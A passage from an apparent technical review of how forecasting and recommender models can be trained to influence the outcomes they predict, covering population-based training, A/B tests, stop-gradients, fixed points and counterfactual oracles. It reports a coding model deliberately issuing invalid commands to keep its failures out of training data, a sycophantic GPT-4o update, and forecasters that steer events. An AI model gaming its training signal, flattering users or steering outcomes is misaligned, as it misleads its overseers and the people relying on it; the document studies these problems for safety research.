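*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard et al., 2017) combines the inner and outer loops in one training run. Population-based training (PBT) trains many copies of a model in parallel with different hyperparameters. At intervals, a poorly performing copy takes on the weights and hyperparameters of a better one (the "exploit" step), then changes the hyperparameters slightly (the "explore" step) and resumes training. The performance measure doesn't have to be differentiable or match the loss used in the inner updates. This is much of the method's appeal, because developers often care about things they can't differentiate, such as translation quality. But it also means that PBT can pass on information about the influence of a model's predictions that the gradients leave out.

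Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran the founding experiments on this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is their name for a change that an algorithm's own behavior causes in the data. They are mainly concerned that a content recommender could raise its accuracy by making its users more predictable.

Krueger and colleagues separate three properties of an incentive. An incentive is present if the behavior would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would perform the behavior more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. It is pursued if the learner performs the behavior. In the fundraising example, the incentive to announce 0.8 is present however developers train the forecaster. Repeated retraining hides it, and selecting on live loss reveals it. A learner may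 not pursue a revealed incentive because the data are too noisy or the network is too small, so a well-behaved model is weak evidence that its training hides the incentive. Krueger and colleagues therefore built tests so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

### Two tests with a delayed reward

In the supervised test, a model repeatedly predicts two numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The best prediction for both on the current step is always zero. However, if the model predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no variance on the next step and is exactly zero. Predicting just above 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the current step, but removes the error from the first number's variance on the next. A model fails the test to the extent that it accepts the larger error now to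 reduce the later one.

The reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the next one by 1, so always cooperating earns 0 per step and always defecting earns −½. The inner loop trains the agent with REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, and a discount factor of zero, so that only the current reward counts. The agent is meant to defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

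Without an outer loop, both stochastic gradient descent and REINFORCE almost never failed. Krueger and colleagues then added PBT, which replaced the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth, judged by performance on the last step of each interval. Populations of PBT learners often failed both tests, and did so more often with shorter intervals and with larger populations. Krueger and colleagues plot average behavior but don't give a failure percentage for each interval.

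The fundraising example shows why both factors matter. Suppose each round of retraining moves every copy toward 0.6 as before, random variation then shifts each copy by up to 0.05 either way, and the outer loop measures live loss exactly. In a large population, some copy always lands near the upper end of that range, and the outer loop keeps it. The kept forecast settles near 0.683 if selection follows every round of retraining, but near 0.653 if three rounds pass between selections, because the extra rounds of the inner loop pull the forecasts closer to 0.6. A smaller population would less often contain a copy so far from the average.

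PBT caused failures even with an interval of a single step. This result is harder to explain, because each agent's score was then a single reward that did not include the later benefits of cooperating. Krueger and colleagues suggest that PBT exploits a correlation between an agent's current and previous actions. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to be in the better state and to earn more.

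They illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. If one starts to defect, it earns ½, and PBT copies it over another agent. On the next step, the copy earns ½ because the last move in its environment was still cooperative, but the original now earns −½. PBT therefore replaces the original with the copy, and the number of defectors stays at two. Both defectors then earn −½ while the three cooperators earn 0, and selection begins to remove the defectors.

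Two control experiments separate this mechanism from the more obvious one, in which the outer loop simply optimizes over a longer horizon. The first used REINFORCE for the outer loop as well, and trained it on the total reward over each interval. Agents then learned to cooperate only when the interval was longer than one step, as we would expect from the more obvious mechanism.

The second control used Q-learning with no outer loop and no weight on later rewards. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would have an average reward of 0 and cooperating an average of −½. But an agent that mostly repeats its previous move usually cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −½. Cooperating can therefore have the higher average reward. When the agent occasionally defects during a cooperative spell, it earns ½,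 and its estimate of the value of defecting rises. If that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating, the agent defects repeatedly, earning −½ each time, and the estimate falls again.

In 10 of 30 runs, the agents cooperated most of the time, typically on 80–90% of steps, and in some runs of 50,000 steps the cooperation showed no sign of stopping. But these agents started with an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting, and in a state where the previous move was cooperative. Without these starting conditions, every agent learned to defect. The mechanism also appears in simulations in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), where pairs of Q-learners played prisoner's dilemmas against each other. They cooperated in irregular cycles over a wide range of payoffs, although they had no memory of past moves and so could not retaliate.

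| Training method | Result | Result with context swapping |
|---|---|---|
| SGD or REINFORCE alone | Almost never failed | Not needed |
| PBT | Often failed with large populations and short intervals | Close to the result without PBT; up to 20% cooperation with 10 learners and one-step intervals |
| REINFORCE with a REINFORCE outer loop | Some cooperation, only at intervals above one step | Much less cooperation |
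| Q-learning, special start | 10 of 30 runs failed | No run failed |

A training method can pass both tests and still teach a forecaster to influence the outcomes it predicts, because the tests concern influence on later steps, whereas a public forecast can influence the outcome used to score it. REINFORCE passes the prisoner's dilemma test because the benefit of cooperating arrives after the reward that REINFORCE credits to the action. In the fundraising example, the benefit is part of that reward, and training with a policy gradient on individually published reports moves the report to 0.8.

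### Context swapping and the news recommender

The last column of the table refers to context swapping, the remedy Krueger and colleagues propose. It places N learners in N separate copies of the environment and moves every learner to another copy after each step. If N is larger than the interval between selections, no learner returns to an environment before the outer loop evaluates that learner. A learner that cooperates still improves its environment, but the next learner placed there gets the benefit. Since PBT ranks learners against one another, helping a competitor lowers the helper's chance of being copied.

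Swapping did not work in a third experiment, a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network learned by supervised training to predict which type of article each user would click, and its predictions determined which article appeared at the top. Showing a user an article increased that type of user's interest in similar articles. How much users liked the top article also affected how likely they were to return. The network could therefore become more accurate by learning its users' tastes, by changing those tastes, or by losing the users who were hard to predict.

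Krueger and colleagues ran the simulation 20 times with PBT and 20 times without, using the same random seeds. Each run had 20 learners, and PBT copied the more accurate ones every ten steps without changing any hyperparameters. With PBT, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests changed both faster and more overall. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

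Some of this could be a side effect of faster learning, since a better recommender also changes its audience sooner. Krueger and colleagues checked this by comparing learners at equal accuracy. Below about 60% accuracy, PBT learners caused less change than ordinary ones, and above it they caused more. This supports their explanation but isn't conclusive, because they measured accuracy on users whom the learners had already changed. If they had also scored every learner on a fixed sample of the original users, they could have shown how much of the gain in accuracy came from better prediction.

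PBT changed the users about as fast and as much with context swapping as without it. Krueger and colleagues attribute the failure to differences that develop among the 20 audiences, which start out identical but soon reflect the articles they have seen. The best recommendations for one audience are then no longer the best for another, so swapping learners among them mostly interferes with learning.

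Context swapping would not help the fundraising forecaster, because a checkpoint whose announced forecast is 0.8 gets its lower loss from the same campaign it forecasts, before any swap. The method also needs many separate copies of the world, which a simulator can supply but a forecaster of elections or bank runs doesn't have.

Researchers have adopted the concept more often than they have pursued the experiments. *AI Alignment* (2023), a broad survey, treats auto-induced shift as one of two main problems that arise when data change between training and use. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a follow-up proposal from the original research team, suggests fine-tuning a language model in the prisoner's dilemma environment with a method that ignores later rewards. If the model still learned to cooperate, that would be a warning sign, although it might only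 be imitating cooperative people in its training data, or it might recognize the test, since the paper describing it is probably in those data. No one appears to have published results from such a test or a full replication of the original experiments.

### How much live data the selection needs

In the two-checkpoint example, live selection prefers 0.8 because of a difference in loss of 0.008. The variance of the squared error is 0.0096 for the checkpoint that announces 0.6 and 0.0783 for the one that announces 0.8. A two-sided test at the 5% level that has an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs

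n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0096 + 0.0783) / 0.008² ≈ 11,000

independent live forecasts for each checkpoint. At 500 questions a day, the rate at which Han and colleagues trained their forecasters, the comparison would take about six weeks. Many forecasts about the same campaign would not speed it up, because they all share one outcome. On stored outcomes, by contrast, about 190 campaigns are enough to show that 0.6 is better, since the difference there is larger and both checkpoints face the same outcomes.

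The required number rises steeply as influence weakens. The table compares the accurate forecast, which stays at 0.6, with the best-scoring forecast for different slopes of the outcome map.

| Slope of the outcome map | Best-scoring forecast | Difference in loss | Live forecasts per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.800 | 0.008 | 11,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.633 | 0.0007 | 470,000 |
| 0.04 | 0.604 | 0.00002 | 520 million |

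When forecasting models only weakly influence a few hundred events, choosing among them by their live results will mostly select for luck. Tests on a recommender with millions of daily users can detect far smaller differences between models.

An outer loop doesn't need statistical significance, however, because it usually just keeps whichever checkpoint has the lower average. The 0.8 checkpoint has the lower average about 61% of the time after 100 live forecasts each, and about 80% after 1,000. A method that makes many such choices, as PBT does, can build up a preference that no single comparison would establish, as long as the inner loop doesn't undo it between choices.

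Influence is much easier to detect than the advantage it gives. Announcing 0.6 for some campaigns and 0.8 for others, chosen at random, produces success rates of 60% and 68%. A test with the same error rates needs about 560 campaigns per forecast to distinguish these rates. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a more drastic version for yes-or-no predictions, which assigns each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by coin flip and compares the outcomes. In the fundraising example, about 20 campaigns per forecast would be enough, though the forecasts would give donors no information. Developers who run such a test before relying on live selection will know whether it could reward steering.

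### Live A/B tests

Models in a product are usually compared with an A/B test, which assigns users at random to one version or the other. The better the test separates the two groups, the more it rewards influence. If donors see forecasts from both checkpoints, some of the success that the 0.8 forecast causes goes to campaigns scored under 0.6. If donors give weight λ to the other checkpoint's forecast and 1 − λ to their own checkpoint's, the expected losses are 0.24 − 0.016λ for the 0.6 checkpoint and 0.232 + 0.048λ for the 0.8 checkpoint. The losses are equal at λ = ⅛, and above that the test selects the accurate 0.6 checkpoint.

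Mixing of this kind is common in recommendation systems, where both versions often learn from the same pool of user data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls the resulting error symbiosis bias, because each algorithm's measured performance depends partly on data the other collected. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) documents the bias in a large field experiment and studies designs that reduce it, including cluster randomization, which assigns whole groups to one version. Companies want these designs so they can predict more accurately how a version will perform once everyone uses it. Because the designs reduce the bias, each version's measured performance also includes more of the effect of changing its own users.

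OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, then began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), stored evaluations had generally looked good and users in a small A/B test had seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had felt its behavior was slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' response. No stored evaluation measured sycophancy, so none offset the A/B result. OpenAI selected the model for users' approval, not for forecasting accuracy. A new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also contributed to the flattery. It is unclear whether the model changed what users wanted or only gave them more of what they already liked.

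The coding tool Cursor has gone through the cycle much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes releasing a new checkpoint of Cursor's Composer model as often as every five hours. Each cycle turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the weights, and runs the new checkpoint through stored tests before release. In A/B tests, the trained version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Because the inner updates are already based on users' reactions, the model can learn to influence users even without selection among checkpoints. The stored tests can detect when a checkpoint has become worse at coding, but they cannot detect whether it has only made its users easier to satisfy.

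Composer learned to change the data used to judge it, but not through persuasion. The developers had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool, so it learned to issue invalid commands deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. This kept those failures out of its training data. Jackson and colleagues fixed the problem by counting invalid commands as failures.

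### How strong the pressure is

Carlsmith, in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, accepts that outer loops can reward a model for effects that its inner updates ignore, but argues that they may have a much weaker influence than gradient descent. His argument is supported by the fact that choosing the best of 1,000 models provides at most ten bits of information, while one gradient step adjusts every weight in the network. Population-based training outweighed the inner loop in the tests by Krueger and colleagues, but those models had only one or two parameters, so chance variation easily produced models that cooperated. In a network with billions of weights, a complicated strategy for manipulating people would have to arise before selection could copy it.

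Under squared error, though, steering a yes-or-no event can be as simple as being overconfident. Checkpoints differ in overconfidence for many ordinary reasons, including how standard GRPO scales its rewards. Where forecasts strongly influence outcomes, live selection will favor some of that overconfidence, while selection on stored outcomes will select against it.

Carlsmith also counts researchers as an outer loop, since they try different learning algorithms and keep the ones that work best, though he considers this pressure weak enough to ignore when estimating the risk that models will scheme against their developers. This loop is also the hardest to find in a description of a training procedure. A team may train only on settled questions and never use PBT, yet drop one training recipe after a quarter of poor public forecasts and keep another after a good quarter. To avoid this, the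 team needs a rule against using deployment results to choose either checkpoints or training recipes.

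## What a stop-gradient guarantees and what it leaves open

Repeated retraining treats recorded outcomes as constants. A stop-gradient makes training software do the same with any chosen quantity, even when the software could trace how it depends on the model. Researchers write it as ⊥. It leaves a value unchanged but sets its derivative to zero:

⊥x = x, and ∇(⊥x) = 0.

No ordinary function has both properties, because a function that always returns its input has a slope of 1. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore treat ⊥ as notation for a software command. *Storchastic* (2021) lists this command as stop_gradient in TensorFlow and JAX and as detach in PyTorch.

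The value of an expression containing ⊥ doesn't determine its derivative, as *Differentiable Particle Filtering without Modifying the Forward Pass* (2021) points out. For example, x² and x·⊥x are equal for every x, but their derivatives are 2x and x. A developer who watches only the reported loss therefore can't tell whether the update includes the influence term. At a forecast of 0.6, the expected loss is 0.24 in both cases.

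Oesterheld and colleagues take the stop-gradient operator from *DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018), which presents a way to estimate derivatives when outcomes are random. They also cite Abram Demski's essay *Partial Agency* (2019), which uses the term more loosely, for systems that optimize through one channel and ignore another. Beliefs are a familiar case, since we want them to change to fit the world and not the other way round. Demski calls this "directionality".

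### Differentiating before or after averaging

Foerster and colleagues write the derivative of an average loss as a sum of two averages over outcomes. With ℓ(p, y) as the loss of forecast p when the outcome is y, the derivative of the performative risk is

∇E[ℓ(p, y)] = E[∇ℓ(p, y)] + E[ℓ(p, y) ∇log P(y; p)].

The first is the accuracy term and the second is the influence term. At a forecast of 0.6 in the running example, they come from these numbers:

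| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Slope of the loss | Slope of the log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.6 | 0.16 | −0.8 | 0.667 |
| Failure | 0.4 | 0.36 | 1.2 | −1 |

The slope of the loss averages 0.6 × −0.8 + 0.4 × 1.2 = 0. The last column times the loss averages 0.064 − 0.144 = −0.08.

Training on recorded outcomes computes only the first average. It differentiates each loss separately, with y already known, and then averages the results. If L(p, q) is the expected loss of forecast p when the event has probability q, then

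E[∇ℓ(p, y)] = ∇L(p, ⊥f(p)).

Differentiating inside the average drops the gradient through the outcome map, just as a stop-gradient on that map would. Foerster and colleagues note that people in reinforcement learning often drop the direct term instead, because the reward usually depends on the sampled action and not on the model's parameters.

The same operator can also restore the influence term. If τ is the log probability of the observed outcome, multiplying the loss by exp(τ − ⊥τ) leaves its value unchanged, because the factor always equals 1. But the factor's derivative equals the derivative of τ, so differentiating the product gives both the influence term and the loss's own gradient. DiCE uses ⊥ this way. Developers could do the same in a simulator that calculates how donors respond. A stop-gradient in the training code is therefore not evidence that training excludes influence, because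 that depends on which quantity the stop-gradient covers.

None of this depends on squared error. For a yes-or-no event, let G(p) be the expected score of an accurate forecast p, with higher scores better. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the derivative of the expected score is

G″(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)G′(p),

and that a stop-gradient removes the second part. If G curves upward everywhere, the remaining part is zero only at a fixed point. Under the logarithmic score, for example, the performative optimum in the running example moves from 0.8 to about 0.73, but training with a stop-gradient still ends at 0.6.

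### A forecaster and a world model

Oesterheld and colleagues show that the stable forecasts (the fixed points) are also the equilibria of a two-player game. The forecaster chooses p and scores best by matching q, while a world model chooses q and scores best by matching f(p). At an equilibrium, neither player gains by changing its choice alone, which requires both p = q and q = f(p). In the fundraising example, both players choose 0.6. If the forecaster chose 0.8 and the world model chose 0.68, the world model couldn't improve its score, but the forecaster could by switching to 0.68.

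This holds only if the players choose at the same time. If the forecaster chooses first and the world model responds, the forecaster can plan for that response and picks 0.8.

Treutlein and Hudson suggest that the two players could be parts of a single AI system, with one part forming beliefs and the other reporting them. The search for a fixed point could then happen inside the model while it works out an answer, before anyone reads a forecast. They note that the game's only equilibria are fixed points, but that whether a trained model reaches one depends on how it has learned to reason.

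For gradient steps, they can say more. Under squared error, a step of size η near a fixed point p\* multiplies the distance to it by about

1 − 2η(1 − f′(p\*)).

If the slope of f at p\* is below 1 and the steps are small enough, the distance to p\* shrinks. In the bank-run example, f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9) has slopes of 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64 at its three fixed points, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. With η = ¼, each step reduces the distance by 30% near 0.1 and by 18% near 0.9. Near 0.6, each step increases the distance by 11%, so training moves away from that forecast even though it is accurate.

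With three or more outcomes, the proof requires the influence to be smaller than the ratio of the score's lowest curvature to its highest. That ratio is 1 for squared error, but for the logarithmic score it depends on the forecast. For example, it is about 0.37 if the fixed point has probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%. Training may still converge when the influence exceeds the ratio, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

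Prediction markets come close to the same result without a stop-gradient. In Oesterheld and colleagues' model, the public forecast is a weighted average of the traders' reports, and each trader is scored on their own report. For a trader with weight w, the influence term is w times its usual size. In the fundraising example, a single trader would report 0.8, but ten equally weighted traders would settle at about 0.607.

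The two solutions also correspond to two theories of rational choice. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what you would expect on learning that you had chosen it, so a forecaster that follows it judges 0.8 by the score it would expect on announcing 0.8, and picks the performative optimum. Causal decision theory counts only what the act brings about. In its deliberational version, an agent revises its choice until it reaches one that still looks best when it expects to make it. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this leads to the fixed points, drawing on the philosopher Hilary Greaves's 2013 study of cases in which the truth of a claim depends on how strongly someone believes it. But the match with causal theory requires the odd assumption that the forecast is correlated with the outcome's probability but doesn't affect it. When donors read a forecast and then give money, the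 forecast causes the donations, so an ordinary causal decision-maker who knew about the donors would also announce 0.8. In a separate essay on oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein therefore call the required theory "lonely" causal decision theory, in which an agent also ignores any effect that passes through other agents.

### The guarantee and its premises

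These results support an argument for trusting a forecaster trained with a stop-gradient. It has five premises:

1. The score is strictly proper.
2. Every update holds the outcomes constant.
3. Nothing else in training gives the model credit for changing outcomes.
4. Training converges.
5. After release, the model behaves as its training shaped it.

If all five conditions hold, the model's public forecasts are accurate even after they influence outcomes, and training never rewarded the model for steering those outcomes. Only accuracy depends on a proper score and convergence, so training doesn't reward steering even in the first updates, when the forecasts may still be badly wrong.

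A strictly proper score isn't enough by itself, because it can reward experts for manipulating the events they predict, as Chan (2022) also found in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*. The stop-gradient helps because the old assumption that a forecast cannot affect the event becomes true within each update.

A stop-gradient also does not correct an improper score. Under absolute error, |y − p|, with outcomes held fixed, the best forecast is 1 for any event more likely than not and 0 for any event less likely than not. In the running example, training that starts above 0.35 ends at a forecast of 1, where 76% of campaigns succeed, and training that starts below 0.35 ends at 0, where 36% succeed. Smaller changes to the score also bias the forecast. If developers add a penalty of 0.1p² to the squared error, the forecast settles at about 0.51, while 57% of campaigns succeed.

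**Constant outcomes.** This premise must hold for every update because the forecast shifts, though modestly, if even some updates follow the full derivative. If one update in ten does, the forecast settles at about 0.607. If half do, it settles at 0.65.

Leaks are easiest to miss when the model predicts both the outcome and how people will react. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a predictor that learns from a fixed dataset and is never rewarded for the consequences of its answers. In one version of its training, the part of the loss about the past shapes the predictor's beliefs about how the world works. The part about the future uses those beliefs, but a stop-gradient prevents errors about the future from changing the explanation of the past.

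Bengio and colleagues have not yet established whether this construction meets their formal requirement. One gap arises if a single neural network makes both kinds of prediction, because they then share weights. The stop-gradient blocks the path through the beliefs, but an update that improves the predictions about the future still changes the shared weights, which can change the beliefs too.

Policy gradients on individually published reports and selection by live results both reward a model for influencing outcomes, regardless of how the inner updates work. Developers therefore have to check the whole training procedure, not just its loss function.

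A method can also satisfy this premise without using derivatives. For example, a Bayesian forecaster publishes a weighted average of several hypotheses' forecasts and gives more weight to hypotheses that predict well. Suppose the dominant hypothesis predicts a 0.8 chance of success, which leads 68% of campaigns to succeed, and a minor rival predicts 0.68. The dominant hypothesis has made the outcomes more predictable, but this helps the rival just as much, and the rival's forecast is also accurate. While the published forecast stays near 0.8, the odds in favor of the rival typically grow about fiftyfold over 100 campaigns. A hypothesis can't gain an advantage over the others from its influence here, because all of them are judged on the same outcomes.

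Retraining doesn't always converge. It can overshoot a fixed point, move away from it, or have no fixed point to reach. Even a model that converges may not be accurate on each question, because the theorems about forecasts assume that the model can choose every forecast freely. Suppose that when the model forecasts p, half the campaigns have a 0.36 + 0.4p chance of success and the other half have a 0.12 + 0.4p chance, but the model can't tell them apart. Training settles on a forecast of 40% for both kinds. Since 40% of all campaigns succeed, the model looks well calibrated, but the true probabilities are 52% for one kind and 28% for the other.

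The premise about behavior after release is the hardest to check, and the conclusion would guarantee little even if it held.

### Accurate forecasts can still steer

The argument gives no reason to expect a harmless fixed point rather than a harmful one. A forecaster that maximized its score among accurate forecasts would be more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that it would never choose a fixed point lying between others, so in the bank example it would choose 0.1 or 0.9. With a stop-gradient, whether training reaches 0.1 or 0.9 depends on where it started.

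Treutlein and Hudson consider this safer because the model isn't choosing among futures to serve a goal of its own. This is an advantage if most fixed points are harmless or if there is only one. But it doesn't protect a bank's depositors when the forecaster happens to start at a prediction, such as 0.61, that leads to a harmful fixed point.

In their essay on oracles, Hudson and Treutlein give some reason to expect that fixed points will tend to look good to the people involved. A forecast affects the world through the people who read it, and they would respond differently if they saw that their response would lead to something bad for them. One exception they give is people selling stock when an oracle predicts a falling market. Each seller acts sensibly, but together they cause the fall. Bank runs work the same way, so the argument is weakest for some of the most damaging self-fulfilling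 forecasts.

Bengio and colleagues leave the choice among fixed points to a separate program around the predictor. That program applies explicit criteria that people can audit, but someone still has to decide which outcome is better.

A series of accurate forecasts can also steer a quantity toward a target. Bengio and colleagues describe a quantity that moves up or down by one unit at each step, where the forecast sets the probability of moving up, within limits of 25% and 75%. Every forecast between those limits is therefore accurate. If a forecaster announces 75% whenever the quantity is below 20 and 25% whenever it is above, a quantity that starts at zero rises by half a unit per step on average, reaches 20 after about 40 steps, and then stays nearby.

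In this example, the accuracy term is zero for every forecast between the limits, so training with a stop-gradient pushes the model neither toward this policy nor away from it. Training with the influence term would be worse because it would push every forecast toward ¼ or ¾, where the next step is easier to predict.

Bengio and colleagues want to rule out such targets by also requiring that training treat equally likely futures alike. If up and down are mirror images, a predictor trained this way can't favor 20 over −20. They acknowledge that it could still steer toward zero, which is its own mirror image.

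### What a model learns from data it cannot affect

Many forecasting models learn only from old records, so their training doesn't reward them for influencing outcomes. People disagree about what these models will do once their forecasts have readers.

Take again the model that learned to report 0.5 from campaigns with no public forecast. It could have learned any of these rules:

| Rule | Forecast on old records | Forecast once public | True probability once public |
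|---|---|---|---|
| Report the chance of success if nobody sees the forecast | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Report a chance that will be right after publication | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Report whatever has the lowest expected loss | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.68 |

All three rules give the same forecasts on the old records, with a loss of 0.25, so no gradient computed from those records can favor one over another. After release, one rule ignores the influence of its forecasts, another accounts for that influence without exploiting it, and the third exploits it.

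Treutlein and Hudson suggest that a model trained on historical data may learn to match its forecasts to its beliefs and never learn to steer, because steering brings no advantage on such data. In their essay on oracles, they also stress that the data leave it unclear which rule the model will follow after release. These positions are compatible because training can reward several rules equally without determining which one the model learns.

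One argument for the honest rules is that they are simpler. Any of these models has to estimate the probability of success. An honest model reports that estimate, whereas a score-maximizing model must also work out which report would score best. This extra step never changes the answer on the training data, so training does not favor it. The argument is reasonable but limited, because a model that has learned to plan for other purposes may already have the machinery for that step, in which case the added complexity is small.

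Safety also depends on whether the model represents the fact that people read its forecasts. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued that self-supervised learning, in which a model learns to fill in missing parts of its data, could lead to manipulative predictions if the model comes to represent itself and its outputs as part of the world. Hudson and Treutlein agree that a model that doesn't represent its own influence would be much safer, but they doubt that developers can keep it that way, because the model might infer its situation from a fact as basic as the existence of machines that make predictions.

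If nobody acts on a prediction until its outcome is known, an update that assigns credit based on that outcome can't reward a self-fulfilling prophecy. The usual objection is that a very capable model could still deduce that such prophecies exist without ever having made one. A good predictor also has to learn how people reacted to the polls, market forecasts and bank runs in historical records, so it would know about such prophecies anyway. This shows that a model could have the ability to steer people with its forecasts, but leaves open whether it would tend to do so to get a better score.

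Performance on the old records also doesn't reveal whether a model has goals that reach beyond a single forecast. Hudson and Treutlein describe a model that cares about its total accuracy over all the questions it will ever answer. It would want many easy questions, and might bend today's forecast to get them. A model that wants to minimize its total inaccuracy would prefer to get no more questions. Another might try to make a forecast come true after announcing it. A model with any of these goals could behave perfectly in training, where its answers don't affect later questions and it never gets a chance to act on an outcome. Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, from the same series as *Partial Agency*, is about the worry that a machine built only to predict could make self-fulfilling prophecies.

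Bengio and colleagues respond to this kind of worry by arguing that dangerous predictors are rare. Causing serious harm would usually take many coordinated errors, including repeated underestimates of the harm itself, and few predictors with any given training loss would make those errors. The researchers prove that the chance of obtaining a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. If the share were one in a million and training could increase it a hundredfold, the chance would be at most one in 10,000.

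These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured either one for a real predictor. The argument is most persuasive if harmful errors would have to arise separately, as coincidences, and less persuasive if one compact rule can produce them all together. "Report whatever has the lowest expected loss" is such a rule, and a model that had learned it would make coordinated errors on every question it could influence. Bengio and colleagues reply that the resulting pattern of errors is rare whatever produces it. Whether it is rare depends on how often training finds such rules, which we can't learn by counting possible error patterns.

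Live data can settle part of the question. Suppose developers publish the forecasts and keep training on the new outcomes, treating those outcomes as constants when they compute gradients. The updates then raise a forecast of 0.5 and lower one of 0.8, so only the model that forecasts 0.6 stays unchanged. Training on outcomes the model has influenced can therefore correct a habit of steering that would never show up in old records, provided that the training doesn't reward the model for its influence. Bengio and colleagues suggest a version that needs fewer resources: create small, artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes, and add the results to the dataset.

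However, the correction applies only to inaccurate forecasts. In the bank example, a forecaster that deliberately picks 0.9 over 0.1 accurately predicts the run it causes, so the records contain no error for the update to correct.

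## Training designs that keep consequences out of the learning signal

A stop-gradient acts only on derivatives, so a forecaster can still learn from its own influence through sampled rewards or live selection. Researchers have proposed four designs that try to prevent this as well: counterfactual oracles, decoupled approval, zero-sum competition between forecasters, and consequence-invariant training. Consequence-invariant training is so far a theoretical proposal, while the other three have at least worked in small simulations.

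### Counterfactual oracles

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose hiding a small, random share of an AI system's answers. They call each such occasion an erasure. Nobody reads the hidden answer, and an automatic process waits for the outcome, scores the answer and rewards the system. On all other occasions the system shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read its answer. The reward is therefore

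R = I · S(y, p),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule. The forecast p can't affect the outcome y when nobody has read it, so the best answer is the event's probability given that nobody reads the forecast. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) adds that the design also works without a reward function, for a system that simply learns to continue a sequence of data.

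Suppose that 36% of fundraising campaigns succeed when donors see no forecast, the same rate as when the forecaster announces 0. A counterfactual oracle then learns to forecast 0.36. Once donors read that forecast, the success rate rises to f(0.36) = 0.504, so the forecast is 14.4 percentage points too low. Its expected squared error is 0.271, compared with 0.24 for the accurate forecast of 0.6. More training doesn't help, because the oracle trains only on campaigns whose donors saw no forecast.

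Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the same error in a simulation. A small neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company had a baseline profit, between 0 and 25, which it earned when nobody saw the prediction. When people did see it, the company earned 70% of its baseline plus 60% of the prediction, so a company with a baseline of 6 and a prediction of 6 earned 7.8. The network's error fell to zero only on hidden predictions. Under the simulation's rule, a network that predicts every baseline perfectly still has a mean squared error of about 19 on published predictions.

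Whether this is a defect depends on the question. The forecast of 0.36 correctly answers "How likely is success if nobody sees this forecast?", and readers who know it answers that question can use it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that turn out wrong because someone acted on them. It is sensible for a warning to state the chance of disaster if nobody is warned.

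The design also has an advantage over training on old records, which, as the previous section explained, can't distinguish a model that ignores its influence from one that exploits it. Here, the decision to hide an answer comes after the model gives it. A contributor to *problems with counterfactual oracles*, an online discussion of the proposal, credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with this point. If the model can't predict which answers will be hidden, it can't behave differently on them. A model that announced 0.8 to attract donations would also announce 0.8 on hidden campaigns, where its expected loss would be 0.424. The honest counterfactual forecast has a loss of 0.230, so training moves the model away from 0.8 and toward that forecast.

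The main drawback is the amount of data required. Estimating a success rate of 36% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,300 campaigns with hidden forecasts. If developers hide 1% of forecasts, they need about 230,000 campaigns in total. Hiding more forecasts speeds up learning but leaves more people without an answer. Developers must also be able to score an answer that nobody acted on. For example, if they ask whether a medical treatment works, they have to test the treatment even when they never see the oracle's answer.

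*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant where erasures happen only inside the system's model of the world, so people can read every real answer. The forecasts then depend on how well that model represents a world where nobody reads them.

In the online discussion, one participant also worried that so many uninformative zero rewards for published answers could stop the oracle from learning anything, and another suggested skipping the update in those cases. If erasure is random, the zeros only multiply a policy gradient's average update by the erasure probability. Skipping those updates does no harm and also removes the concern for other learning methods.

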